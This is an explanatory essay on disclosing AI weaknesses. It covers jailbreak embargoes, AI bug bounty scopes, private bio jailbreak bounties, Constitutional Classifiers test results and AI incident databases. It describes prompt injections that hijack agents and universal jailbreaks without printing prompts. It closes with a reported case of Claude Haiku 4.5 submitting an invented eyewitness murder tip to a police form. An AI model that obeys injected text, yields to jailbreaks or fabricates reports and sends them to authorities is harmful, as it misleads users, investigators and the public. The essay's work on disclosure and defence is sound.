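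That embargo could end once the companies restricted the optional features of the query interface that the attack depended on, which they could do without changing the model. Zou and colleagues had no such fix to wait for. Their notice gave companies time to block particular examples, but a longer embargo would not have produced a fix for the rest.

*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) describes a way to discover the settings a service uses to choose its words. The weakness was in the many products that companies had built on language models, and the researchers decided that there were too many of these companies to contact. They experimented only on their own systems, suggested a countermeasure and used the paper itself as the notice.

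One argument made in 2023 and 2024 for publishing jailbreaks still holds, since more than one person is likely to think of a simple attack. But Zou and colleagues and Anthropic also relied on the limited abilities of the models of their day, and that reason stops applying as models improve. Relying on it today requires checking what a jailbroken model could now help someone do.

### The case for publishing

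The best evidence that publicity makes companies act comes from ordinary software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the vulnerability site SecurityFocus to study how quickly vendors released patches. Disclosure raised a vendor's chance of releasing an outstanding patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

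Suppose a secret vulnerability has a 1% chance of being patched each day. Half of such vulnerabilities will then have a patch after about 69 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, half will have one after about 27 days. These rates are invented, but they show that the effect is large enough to matter to anyone waiting for a patch.

Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded faster to severe vulnerabilities, which suggests that a developer will feel little pressure to respond quickly to a jailbreak rated "low severity". Vendors responded more slowly to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had not disclosed, which is a reason to publish through a respected coordinator.

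Their data come from the early 2000s and concern products whose makers could write a patch. Making a patch two and a half times as likely makes no difference when the chance of one is zero. Jailbreaks usually fall somewhere between flaws that can be patched and flaws that can't. Anthropic reported in 2024 that extra training only delayed its long-input attack, but one method of screening and altering prompts before they reached the model cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. Publicity could plausibly speed up that sort of repair, but it could also push a developer to block the published wording and leave close variants alone.

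Some anecdotal evidence suggests that a public note does not guarantee even that much. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item, relays the account of a security researcher who reported two working jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, he retried one of them, apparently the Inception jailbreak that CERT/CC had published 19 months earlier. He says that identical prompts still worked on Claude and that Anthropic did not answer his messages. This account is secondhand and gives only his side. If he is right, though, a repair had either failed or not carried over to a newer model, and nobody would have known without a retest.

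The need to warn users is a weaker reason to publish jailbreaks than to publish prompt injections, because a person who never types a jailbreak has nothing to switch off for protection. The warning is more useful to a company that builds a public chatbot on someone else's model, which can add its own filter, keep the chatbot away from dangerous subjects or choose another supplier. To make these decisions, the company needs to know which models are affected and how often the attack succeeds, but not the prompts themselves.

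The strongest argument for publishing jailbreaks is that others can then replicate them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, a July 2026 post on a cryptography blog, points out that when a full attack discovered by an AI model runs in a few hours, the finder can share the code and let anyone confirm that it works. Subtler results may need a formal proof, and experts still have to check that the proof addresses the right statement. Jailbreaks are usually easy to check, since doing so takes an account and a few minutes.

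The check may not work for long, because the developer can block the prompts once they are public. Later readers then can't tell whether the original claim was true. A coordinator can address this by reproducing the attack before publication, as CERT/CC did with ChatGPT. Other researchers then have to trust CERT/CC, but they don't need to see the prompts to know that someone independent has tried them.

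### The case for withholding

Secrecy is most defensible when publication would give attackers a lasting tool without giving defenders a fix to install. Lohn and Hoffman found that some vulnerabilities already stay secret because no patch is possible, few users would receive the patch, or the software has other known holes that nobody has fixed. A universal jailbreak, which works across many requests, can meet all three conditions. Developers have no complete fix, people who have downloaded a model can keep running the old copy, and one more jailbreak makes little difference to a model that already has several.

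Lohn and Hoffman reported this reasoning but did not accept it as a general policy for machine learning, since users can reduce the risk without a patch. They also wanted disclosures to include more working demonstrations, because security teams often run a customised model and can only find out whether it is vulnerable by attacking it. They thought publishing demonstrations was fairly safe because attacks on machine learning tended to be brittle and to fail outside the laboratory.

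That last point was reasonable in March 2022, when their example was a painted pattern meant to hide a missile launcher from an image classifier. The pattern might fail if the shading looked wrong in a single frame. The point applies poorly to universal jailbreaks. CERT/CC's two jailbreaks worked on seven or eight commercial services with almost no change in wording, and using one doesn't require paint, a particular camera angle or access to the target's building. A company with its own filters still needs test cases to find out whether the filters work, but its supplier can send it the prompts privately.

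Whether to publish a jailbreak depends largely on how long it would otherwise stay secret. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that somebody else discovers it. The chance that someone has found it is then about 60% after 90 days and 97% after a year. If the finder waits for a permanent fix before publishing, other people will probably have the method by then.

Zou and colleagues were probably right that a dedicated team would find their attack, but far more people can copy a prompt from a web page than could find the attack themselves. Withholding the prompts therefore still does some good after a few experts have them. How much good depends on what the model can help a novice do, so the case for withholding is much stronger for a jailbreak that unlocks advice on biological weapons than for one that produces rude poems.

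### Announcing the weakness without the method

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had turned up weaknesses in some cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Each company had made its discovery independently. These weaknesses are mathematical and have no connection to jailbreaks, but the companies faced a similar choice about what to publish. Before the announcement, they told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They told the public that the weaknesses did not affect the newer post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat, but withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

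The dates could help a rival judge how hard the search had been. Even from the announcement alone, other searchers learn that there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently thought these risks worth taking, because "American labs are not the only research labs" and defenders needed time to move to the new standards. Both companies brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027.

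A partial announcement can also cause alarm. The US government issued an urgent call to change cryptography on 2 December, three days before the companies explained their part in it. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. People who know that something is broken, but not what, have to guess how bad it is. Publishing the government's advice and the companies' explanation on the same day might have reduced the guessing.

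In July Anthropic had made the opposite choice about other cryptographic findings. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes in some detail an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. The simplest explanation for the difference is that neither attack affects any system in use.

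The parallel with cryptography holds only in part for jailbreaks. The cryptographic warning was useful even with the method withheld, because a replacement already existed. If a developer announced "our model has a universal jailbreak", customers would have fewer options, although a school might wait to adopt the model and a company could restrict the subjects its chatbot discusses. Demonstrating a jailbreak only on an old model that nobody uses does not make it safe to publish, because the same wording may work on current models.

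### Sharing among developers

Developers can also share a jailbreak with one another without telling the public. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. In June 2026 its executive director told a congressional subcommittee that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026).

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws (including jailbreaks), threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The scope is narrow because the members wanted to manage risks to national security and public safety, such as chemical and biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum had already helped Anthropic notify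 researchers at other firms before Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared repositories of jailbreaks, which had helped them improve their safeguards. The Forum gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many jailbreaks the members exchanged or how many they blocked as a result.

This arrangement is attractive for a weakness that many models share, because a developer learns of the method before attackers read about it and can test its own model with the real prompts. Rivals also need legal protection to talk to each other, and the Forum designed its process with antitrust and intellectual property rules in mind. Frontier Model Forum (2026) has since called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing. It also describes voluntary briefings in which a developer tells a government agency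 about a new capability or early results from its own testing. The cryptographic findings reached Washington in roughly this way.

The Forum's membership is too small to cover the jailbreaks in CERT/CC's April note. Five of the eight affected services belong to Forum members. DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X are not members, so CERT/CC had to contact them separately. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. That would help a company like Mistral AI, but not independent finders, companies that build on a model, or the public. None of them can check whether a member acted on what it received.

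### Delaying the details

A finder can also give the developer full details immediately and release more to the public later. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, adopted rules of this kind in August 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws such as sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its users. Transluce normally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and generally waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless the developer is trying in good faith to fix it and both sides agree to an extension. For a behavioural flaw, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice, partly by considering whether publicity would help consumers choose safer products.

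Transluce's policy counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, even though its definition requires a specific, feasible technical fix and universal jailbreaks often have none. The policy handles this through exceptions that let Transluce withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, especially when a model's weights are public and nobody can patch it, and give developers more detail than it publishes. The 60-day limit therefore applies to telling the public that the jailbreak exists, and the prompts can stay private for longer.

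These waiting periods are getting shorter for software flaws. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's window from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for all others. The policy does not cover jailbreaks. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that the new deadlines start in 2027 and that Anthropic shortened them because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. For example, if AI raises the daily chance of rediscovery from 1% to 3%, someone else is about as likely to find the flaw within 30 days as they used to be within 90.

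The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks to the extent that AI can also search for them. It supports warning early more than publishing the prompts early, because a shorter deadline does not help a developer who has no fix to finish.

Finders can also disclose more detail about some flaws than others. The security company Alt Security did this in November 2026 with dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol. According to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), it publicly identified five flaws that had fixes available and reported the others only in private. Many of those had not yet been fixed. Companies that use such software learned that more flaws existed but not whether their own product had one. That uncertainty is uncomfortable, but knowing that more flaws exist is reason enough to limit what these tools can reach.

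Transluce may also withhold some attack prompts from its disclosures so that it can later check whether a developer has fixed the broader problem or only blocked the examples it saw. Someone who had kept a few variants of Inception private could run them against each new model and publish the date, the model's name and the number of successes. That would put pressure on a developer who had marked the report "resolved", and attackers would learn only that the method still worked.

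## What AI companies' bug bounties pay for

An AI developer's bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting problems within a published scope. The scope classifies weaknesses by whether the company will pay for them and how much. OpenAI offered at most $20,000 when it opened its first bounty in April 2023, and according to Fortune (2023) most of the early rewards were between $200 and $300. OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty now pays up to $100,000, DIGIT reports.

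Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all pay for reports of some attacks on other people's accounts or data. In their public programmes, none of them normally pays for a jailbreak that affects only the user's own conversation. They differ more over weaknesses that fall between these two.

### Google

In October 2023, Google (2023) published a table of attacks on AI products and marked each one in or out of scope. For most of them, the decision depends on whether the attack hurts someone other than the attacker.

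- *Prompt attacks.* Google paid for a prompt injection that the victim cannot see and that changes the victim's account, or one that reaches a tool whose decisions affect victims. It did not pay for jailbreaks or false statements that people produce in their own sessions.
- *Training data.* Making a model repeat its training data counted only if the data were sensitive and not public.
- *Manipulated models.* A hidden trigger in a model counted only if the model's output could then change a victim's account or data.
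- *Misclassification.* Fooling a classifier counted if the classifier was a security control and an attacker could gain by fooling it.
- *Model theft.* Extracting the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model counted, but an approximate copy did not.

Google also refused to pay for harm that people could already do with other tools, and for problems it already knew about.

Under the bounty rule on misclassification, reporting that an altered photograph can fool a classifier earns a reward if the classifier controls access to a door, but not if it only sorts holiday pictures. CERT/CC's note on gradient descent doesn't make this distinction.

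These criteria belonged to a programme for "abuse risks", which are close to design hazards. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Such risks are "often inherent to product features", so Google often keeps the feature and adds protection against large-scale abuse. For example, a social network might let people look up which of their contacts use it. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could build a huge database of users. Google would pay for a report of this risk even though the feature works as designed.

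Google moved its AI products into a separate programme in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that two Google staff conceded the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear". Most of the eight new categories group attacks by their effect, whereas the 2023 table grouped them by technique. The most serious attacks, those that change a victim's account or data, earn up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini, or up to $30,000 with bonuses for novelty and a well-written report. The same attacks earn up to $15,000 in a less prominent product, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

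SecurityWeek also lists jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues (a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend) as out of scope. Prompt injection is an obvious way to attack someone's account through an assistant, so Google most likely pays for the damage an injection causes but not for the injection itself. Someone who persuades Gemini to ignore its instructions in their own chat gets nothing, but *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that sending a calendar invitation that makes a victim's assistant take unwanted actions can earn a reward. FireTail's hidden calendar text, which Google reportedly dismissed as social engineering, was similar, but it misled the user rather than making Gemini act.

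Google says it made the exclusions because a bounty is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It wants the bounty to attract reports of security and abuse problems and reward them quickly. It asks people to report bad content through each product's feedback function and to include the model and the context. Google presumably learns more from thousands of these reports than from one carefully documented jailbreak.

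Google has continued to pay for AI flaws under the narrower scope. Researchers had earned just over $430,000 for them by the time the new programme opened. Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, including $390,000 through the new programme, according to heise online's *Google*. That is about 5% of the $17 million that Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports for vulnerabilities of all kinds. An invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports on AI products and over $400,000 in rewards, so invited researchers probably earned much of the year's total.

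### OpenAI and the 50% test

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". SecurityWeek reports that "design and implementation issues" are in scope if they could lead to material harm. If users can reach data or features beyond their permissions, the report still belongs in the Security Bug Bounty, and staff can move reports between the two. A finder therefore no longer has to prove that a weakness is a vulnerability before OpenAI will consider paying for it. The safety programme pays much less than the security one, though, with a top reward of $7,500, according to SecurityWeek.

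OpenAI applies different tests to different reports:

1. If an outsider's text hijacks a victim's agent, so that it does something harmful or leaks sensitive information, the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time.
2. If an agent performs some other potentially harmful action, the report must show "plausible and material harm".
3. A flaw outside the listed categories must offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI decides these case by case.

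The second test doesn't require actual harm, so it can cover a weakness before an attacker uses it. The third is whether OpenAI can do something specific about the flaw. Both are sensible tests for a triage team to apply, but the 50% test is harder to defend.

If a hostile email takes control of the mail assistant one time in ten, it fails the test by a wide margin. But an attacker who sends it to a thousand customers should expect to hijack 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 of their assistants. If the attempts are independent, the chance that every one fails is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁶. An attack that works 60% of the time passes the test, but if it takes so much preparation that the attacker can try it on only five people, the attacker should expect to hijack three assistants.

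The result also depends on what counts as one attempt, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't define. If seven of the weaker emails go to the same customer, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%, so the batch passes the test even though each email would fail it alone.

Real attempts are not fully independent. The email might always work on the tenth of customers who use a certain setting and never on anyone else. Sending seven emails to one person would then achieve no more than sending one, but emailing a thousand customers would still produce about a hundred victims. OpenAI might also notice the campaign and block it, and that possibility is a better reason to discount the attack than its success rate in a test.

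A success-rate threshold does make reports easier to check. If an attack works half the time, staff have a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once in five attempts. If it works one time in ten, they need 29 attempts for a 95% chance. Sending 29 emails by hand would be tedious, but an AI company could almost certainly automate it.

The programme's detailed rules are apparently more flexible than the announcement. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes them as accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits" with high impact, provided the researcher shows that the result is not a fluke. A researcher could do that for the one-in-ten email by sending it 200 times to a test account and reporting about 20 successes. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* notes that victim accounts must be test accounts the researcher owns. People who read only the announcement may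 never submit such a report.

The same post calls 50% "far too high" and suggests that a single working case might be enough. The criticism of 50% is right for attacks that are easy to repeat, but one success means little unless the finder also reports how many attempts failed. The post's main example is a terrorist group that needs only one successful jailbreak, but the 50% test does not apply to jailbreaks, which OpenAI excludes.

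Google's older abuse programme paid less for unlikely attacks. A high-impact technique earned up to $13,337 if its probability was high and $1,337 if it was low. Google judged probability by the attacker's prerequisites and the chance that the victim would notice. It didn't consider how often a model misbehaves, but a sliding scale would work for that too.

At the time of the post, OpenAI's safety programme had paid only six rewards, and the average over the previous three months was the minimum of $250. The post dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before the public launch, so some of that period may have been a private trial. Its author thinks the rewards were most likely few and small because OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also considers that the programme may have had too few participants or that OpenAI may have been stingy. OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepted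 or rejected, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. The policy dated 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, though Anthropic invites people to report safety problems by email. Since that month, according to Anthropic (2026), the company has also directed users of its older, separate disclosure programme to the bounty.

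Every submission needs a working proof of concept, which rules out reports that only describe a design. Anthropic may also close "theoretical" reports generated by automated scanners or AI. The requirement spares staff many plausible but false reports, but it also excludes correct warnings about a design.

Anthropic pays one bounty for all vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. It is also working on a general fix for attacks that bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, and will probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix would cover them. If a user turns on a mode that accepts all edits automatically and other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic holds the user responsible. This is one of the stronger forms of the consent argument, because the user has to turn the mode on.

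Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, a finder may get $100 if their report leads the company to describe a risk in its documentation. Anthropic did roughly that after OX Security's first report on the Model Context Protocol, so a similar report might qualify. The payment gives finders something for reporting a hazard that the company won't repair, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone to spend weeks on research.

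Microsoft puts more weight on severity. In February 2025 it began paying up to $5,000 for moderate flaws in its consumer Copilot products, according to its *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025). ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft has since extended its bounties to all its products. A new product therefore no longer needs its own programme to be covered.

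For the workplace version of Copilot, Microsoft normally does not pay for prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker. This rule would not exclude EchoLeak. Microsoft also excludes publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that the security community already knows about, and "patterns or categories" for which it is investigating broad mitigations. A finder may not learn that Microsoft is investigating a category until after submitting a report.

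For Copilot's consumer version, Microsoft tells people to report flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. OpenAI's public safety bounty doesn't pay for jailbreaks either. Microsoft might still pay the finder, but only through its Standard Award Policy, under which a report outside one bounty's scope may still qualify.

### Private bounties for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for jailbreaks in one area because they consider the possible harm there severe enough. Both run private bounties for universal jailbreaks that could help someone make biological weapons, and Anthropic's earlier rounds also covered chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Participants get a fixed list of forbidden questions and must find one method that makes the model answer all of them.

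OpenAI ran its first bio bounty on ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and followed it with one on GPT-5. Each offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that worked on all ten of its questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five questions and required the prompt to work on all of them from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuing programme and raised the reward to $50,000. It did not explain the increase, which might reflect more dangerous models, a shortage of successful attacks or both.

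Applicants to OpenAI's programme give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. For GPT-5.5, the agreement covered all prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications. Keeping prompts confidential makes sense, but because the agreement also covered findings, a tester who beat the safeguards could not tell the public even that the safeguards had failed. OpenAI reported no results from earlier rounds when it announced the new programme.

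Anthropic started earlier and has published much more. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks against an unreleased safety system. The system used classifiers, in this case separate models that screen users' messages and the main model's answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to break it, and nobody found one method that got answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so it was not yet practical.

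Anthropic then put a version that was cheaper to run on public trial for a week in February 2025, challenging participants to get it to answer eight questions. It withstood attacks for five days. By the end, 339 people had made more than 300,000 attempts, and four of them had obtained answers to all eight questions, one with a method that Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours that all participants spent. That is a low price for expert labour, though many participants may have joined for the challenge, since Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day.

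The trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants got feedback on their progress from an automatic grader, whereas someone who wanted a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them as attacks appeared.

Anthropic's top reward rose to $25,000 in May 2025. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says that Anthropic invited only experienced testers or people with demonstrated expertise in jailbreaks, so that staff could reply quickly. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks seen on social media or forums, without promising payment. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the private bounty has since offered up to $35,000, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

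*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported later tests comparing several versions of Anthropic's safeguards. It counted an attack as high-risk if, for at least six of eight questions, the attack got answers at least half as good as those of a model without safeguards.

| Safeguard | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
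| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |

The four universal attacks on the first version took an average of 27 hours to find, while the only one on the second version took 100. Per attempt, the second version had fewer than half as many high-risk attacks as the first. But this comparison rests on two attacks, and if both versions had been equally easy to break, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

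The zero in the last row needs even more caution, because experts working outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools. The value of an unclaimed bounty as evidence depends on how thoroughly people searched, as it does for "Exploitation: none" in a CVE record. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on a further version without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic at least published enough for readers to judge how hard people had tried, without printing prompts that anyone could reuse against its products.

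### What an exclusion means

Companies sometimes exclude weaknesses from a public bug bounty even though they consider them important. OpenAI's private reward of $50,000 for a biological jailbreak is more than six times the maximum in its public safety programme, which excludes jailbreaks. Google likewise told researchers that it "cares deeply" about the issues it had excluded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, but OpenAI's reward is stronger evidence because it commits money. Other weaknesses are excluded because they are unimportant. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that produce rude language or facts that anyone could find with a search engine, and it has little apparent reason to pay for those.

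The better explanation for excluding many ordinary jailbreaks is that they are already known. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) quoted a "broad recognition that all currently deployed models are jailbreakable to some extent", so another example adds little. But companies also exclude problems that only they know about, and customers can't protect themselves from problems they haven't been told about. An established security team can reasonably decline to pay twice for the same flaw, but it has less excuse for leaving customers uninformed when it has no fix to offer.

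The third explanation, that a company can't fix the problem one report at a time, comes closest to the companies' own reasoning. OpenAI's rules, as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post, describe disallowed content as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Microsoft's exclusion for broad mitigations and Anthropic's for permission prompts reflect similar reasoning. A bounty normally pays for one flaw, which the company then fixes. If thousands of differently worded prompts exploit the same weakness, the company could pay for every one and still have the weakness.

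The argument shows that paying for every variant is a bad idea, but not that reports are useless until a complete fix exists. Anthropic's testing revealed two general kinds of attack that its older classifiers handled badly, and Cunningham and colleagues redesigned the system in response instead of blocking individual prompts. A fixed set of questions and a strict standard for success kept the number of rewards manageable. Google's payments for abuse risks also show that a company can reward people for reporting a danger inherent in a feature.

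The post's author wants every company to pay for jailbreaks that give substantial help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and for reports of agents that harm their users. They also want companies to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, and to let more people into the private programmes. Publishing examples would be the easiest of these changes, though the examples would have to leave out anything an attacker could reuse. Companies would probably do best to pay for dangerous content only in private programmes, where staff can check the answers without inviting the general public to produce them.

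None of these programmes fits the original report on the mail assistant very well, because the reviewer described a design and never tried an attack. Anthropic's rules would exclude the report because it lacks a working proof of concept. At Microsoft, it might fall into a category the company is already investigating. Google might accept it as an abuse risk if the reviewer could describe a convincing attack, but its AI programme emphasises what happens to a victim.

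OpenAI's case-by-case clause offers the best chance of a bounty, but the outcome could depend on how the reviewer words the report. The same hazard can be described as "Language models confuse instructions with text", which has no discrete remedy, or as "This assistant sends mail without asking the user", where the obvious remedy is an approval step. Even with the second wording, staff might classify the report as agent hijacking, and the reviewer would then need an attack that works at least half the time.

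If no bounty accepts the report, the finder can send it to the company's ordinary security contact without expecting money. The finder should also ask whether the company's confidentiality terms still apply. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but its policy asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until they have written confirmation that they may, and it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. A company that closes a report as out of scope could give this permission in the same message that explains the exclusion.

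## How AI incident databases treat harm that has not happened

Even with that permission, the finder needs somewhere to publish. Several organisations run public, searchable databases of AI failure reports, and a supplier that has refused a report cannot stop them from listing it. The best known of these databases began as a record of harms and near harms. Its editors soon had to decide how to handle reports of weaknesses that have not yet caused harm, like the one on the mail assistant.

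### Where four collections draw the line

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, opened to the public in November 2020. Two years later it held more than 300 incidents, and its review queue had filled with reports that failed its criteria but still seemed worth keeping. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed three categories:

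- *Incident*: "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated."
- *Issue*: an alleged harm from an AI system that "has yet to occur or be detected".
- *Variant*: an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database.

Editors can list a report without proving it because the harm need only be "alleged." Incidents include close calls ("near harm"), so an issue is either something earlier than a close call or a harm that nobody has noticed.

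The queue contained at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. None described a known case of mistaken identity, so the editors were waiting for one. They could have argued that the system's mere existence harmed Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But an AIID incident must be something that would not have happened without the AI, and removing the cameras might not remove the harm done by the people who ran the checkpoints. With a category for issues, the editors could list the reports without settling that argument.

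McGregor and colleagues took the idea partly from the CVE list, which separates a known vulnerability in web server software from the exposure of private data. In their view, nobody should have to wait for an exposure before dealing with the vulnerability. But they proposed permanent identifiers only for incidents and variants, which makes issues easy to overlook.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses different categories. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A serious AI incident involves a death or a serious form of one of these harms. Disruption of infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible"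 to qualify.

The definition of an AI hazard is almost identical to that of an AI incident, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Perset and Aranda add that hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, and can arise at any stage of the system's life. They also count near misses as hazards, whereas the AIID counts them as incidents, so a combined total of "incidents" from both sources would mix two definitions.

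The mail assistant is clearly a hazard under the OECD definition, because a stranger who can send mail in a customer's name could cause financial harm. But the definition is so broad that it also covers many other products, including almost any chatbot that speaks for a company, because the OECD sets no probability for "plausibly" and counts damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property.

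The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects conditions rather than events, so an entry does not require that anyone was harmed. The survey of 12 reporting systems by Longpre and colleagues lists AVID's scope as "Vulnerability, Hazard", while the AIID, the OECD and AIAAIC also accept incidents. Of the four collections, AVID is the most natural place for the report on the mail assistant.

AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Including controversies widens its scope considerably, because people can object publicly to a system that has not hurt anyone. According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), the repository focuses on broad effects such as job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. It counts "issues" separately from incidents.

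### How reports get in

All four collections have a category for harm that has not happened, or at least accept reports of it. Whether a particular hazard reaches them depends much more on their sources.

The AIID and AIAAIC let the public submit reports, which editors then review, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that their entries come mainly from news and trade media. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects reports automatically. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) explain in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* that it searches reputable news outlets in real time, selecting them by web traffic ranking. They planned to add open submissions later.

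A collection built from news cannot include a weakness that nobody has written about. The reviewer who spotted the weakness in the mail assistant's design would have to submit the report personally or interest a journalist in it, which would be hard when the email program has not yet been misused. The AIID's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), acknowledged that incidents with more press reports are typically more damaging or more sensational. A hazard has done no damage, so it has to be sensational to attract coverage, and the database will tend to include frightening hazards rather than likely ones.

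The databases also omit harm that nobody notices, such as mail that the assistant sends on a stranger's orders. The AIID's definition of an issue allows for harm that has yet to "be detected", but someone still has to suspect it. Even reported cases can be unclear. After reviewing more than 750 incidents, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that uncertainty in incident reports is unavoidable.

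AIAAIC provides a rare side-by-side count of the two categories, with 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, or about two issues for every five incidents. These figures are old, and they are weak evidence of how common hazards are because the ratio mostly reflects which cases people chose to write about and editors chose to keep. If most weaknesses never cause harm, a complete list would contain far more issues than incidents.

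*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes a way to link each new report automatically to similar incidents already in the AIID. This should save editors a lot of work on repeated failures, but it may not help with a new kind of hazard, which has no earlier incident to match. The same paper calls AIID issues "speculative or potential harms", which understates some of them. The mail assistant, for example, can already send mail, and only the attack is speculative.

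Direct submissions would do more, and the OECD's framework is fairly well suited to them. It has 29 criteria, chosen from 88 in existing systems, and only seven are mandatory. One is severity, rated on a scale from "hazard" to "disaster". Product and company names are optional. Someone could therefore report a weakness shared by every assistant that reads email from strangers without naming a product, whereas a CVE record must name at least one affected product.

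Some mandatory fields suit hazards less well. The reporter has to choose a type of harm before any harm has occurred, and must also provide supporting material. For the mail assistant, this material could be the product's documentation. For a hazard inside a company, the only evidence may be records that an employee has no right to share.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On one page, from a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in and submitted the form for tips. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*, reported that the tip contained an invented eyewitness account.

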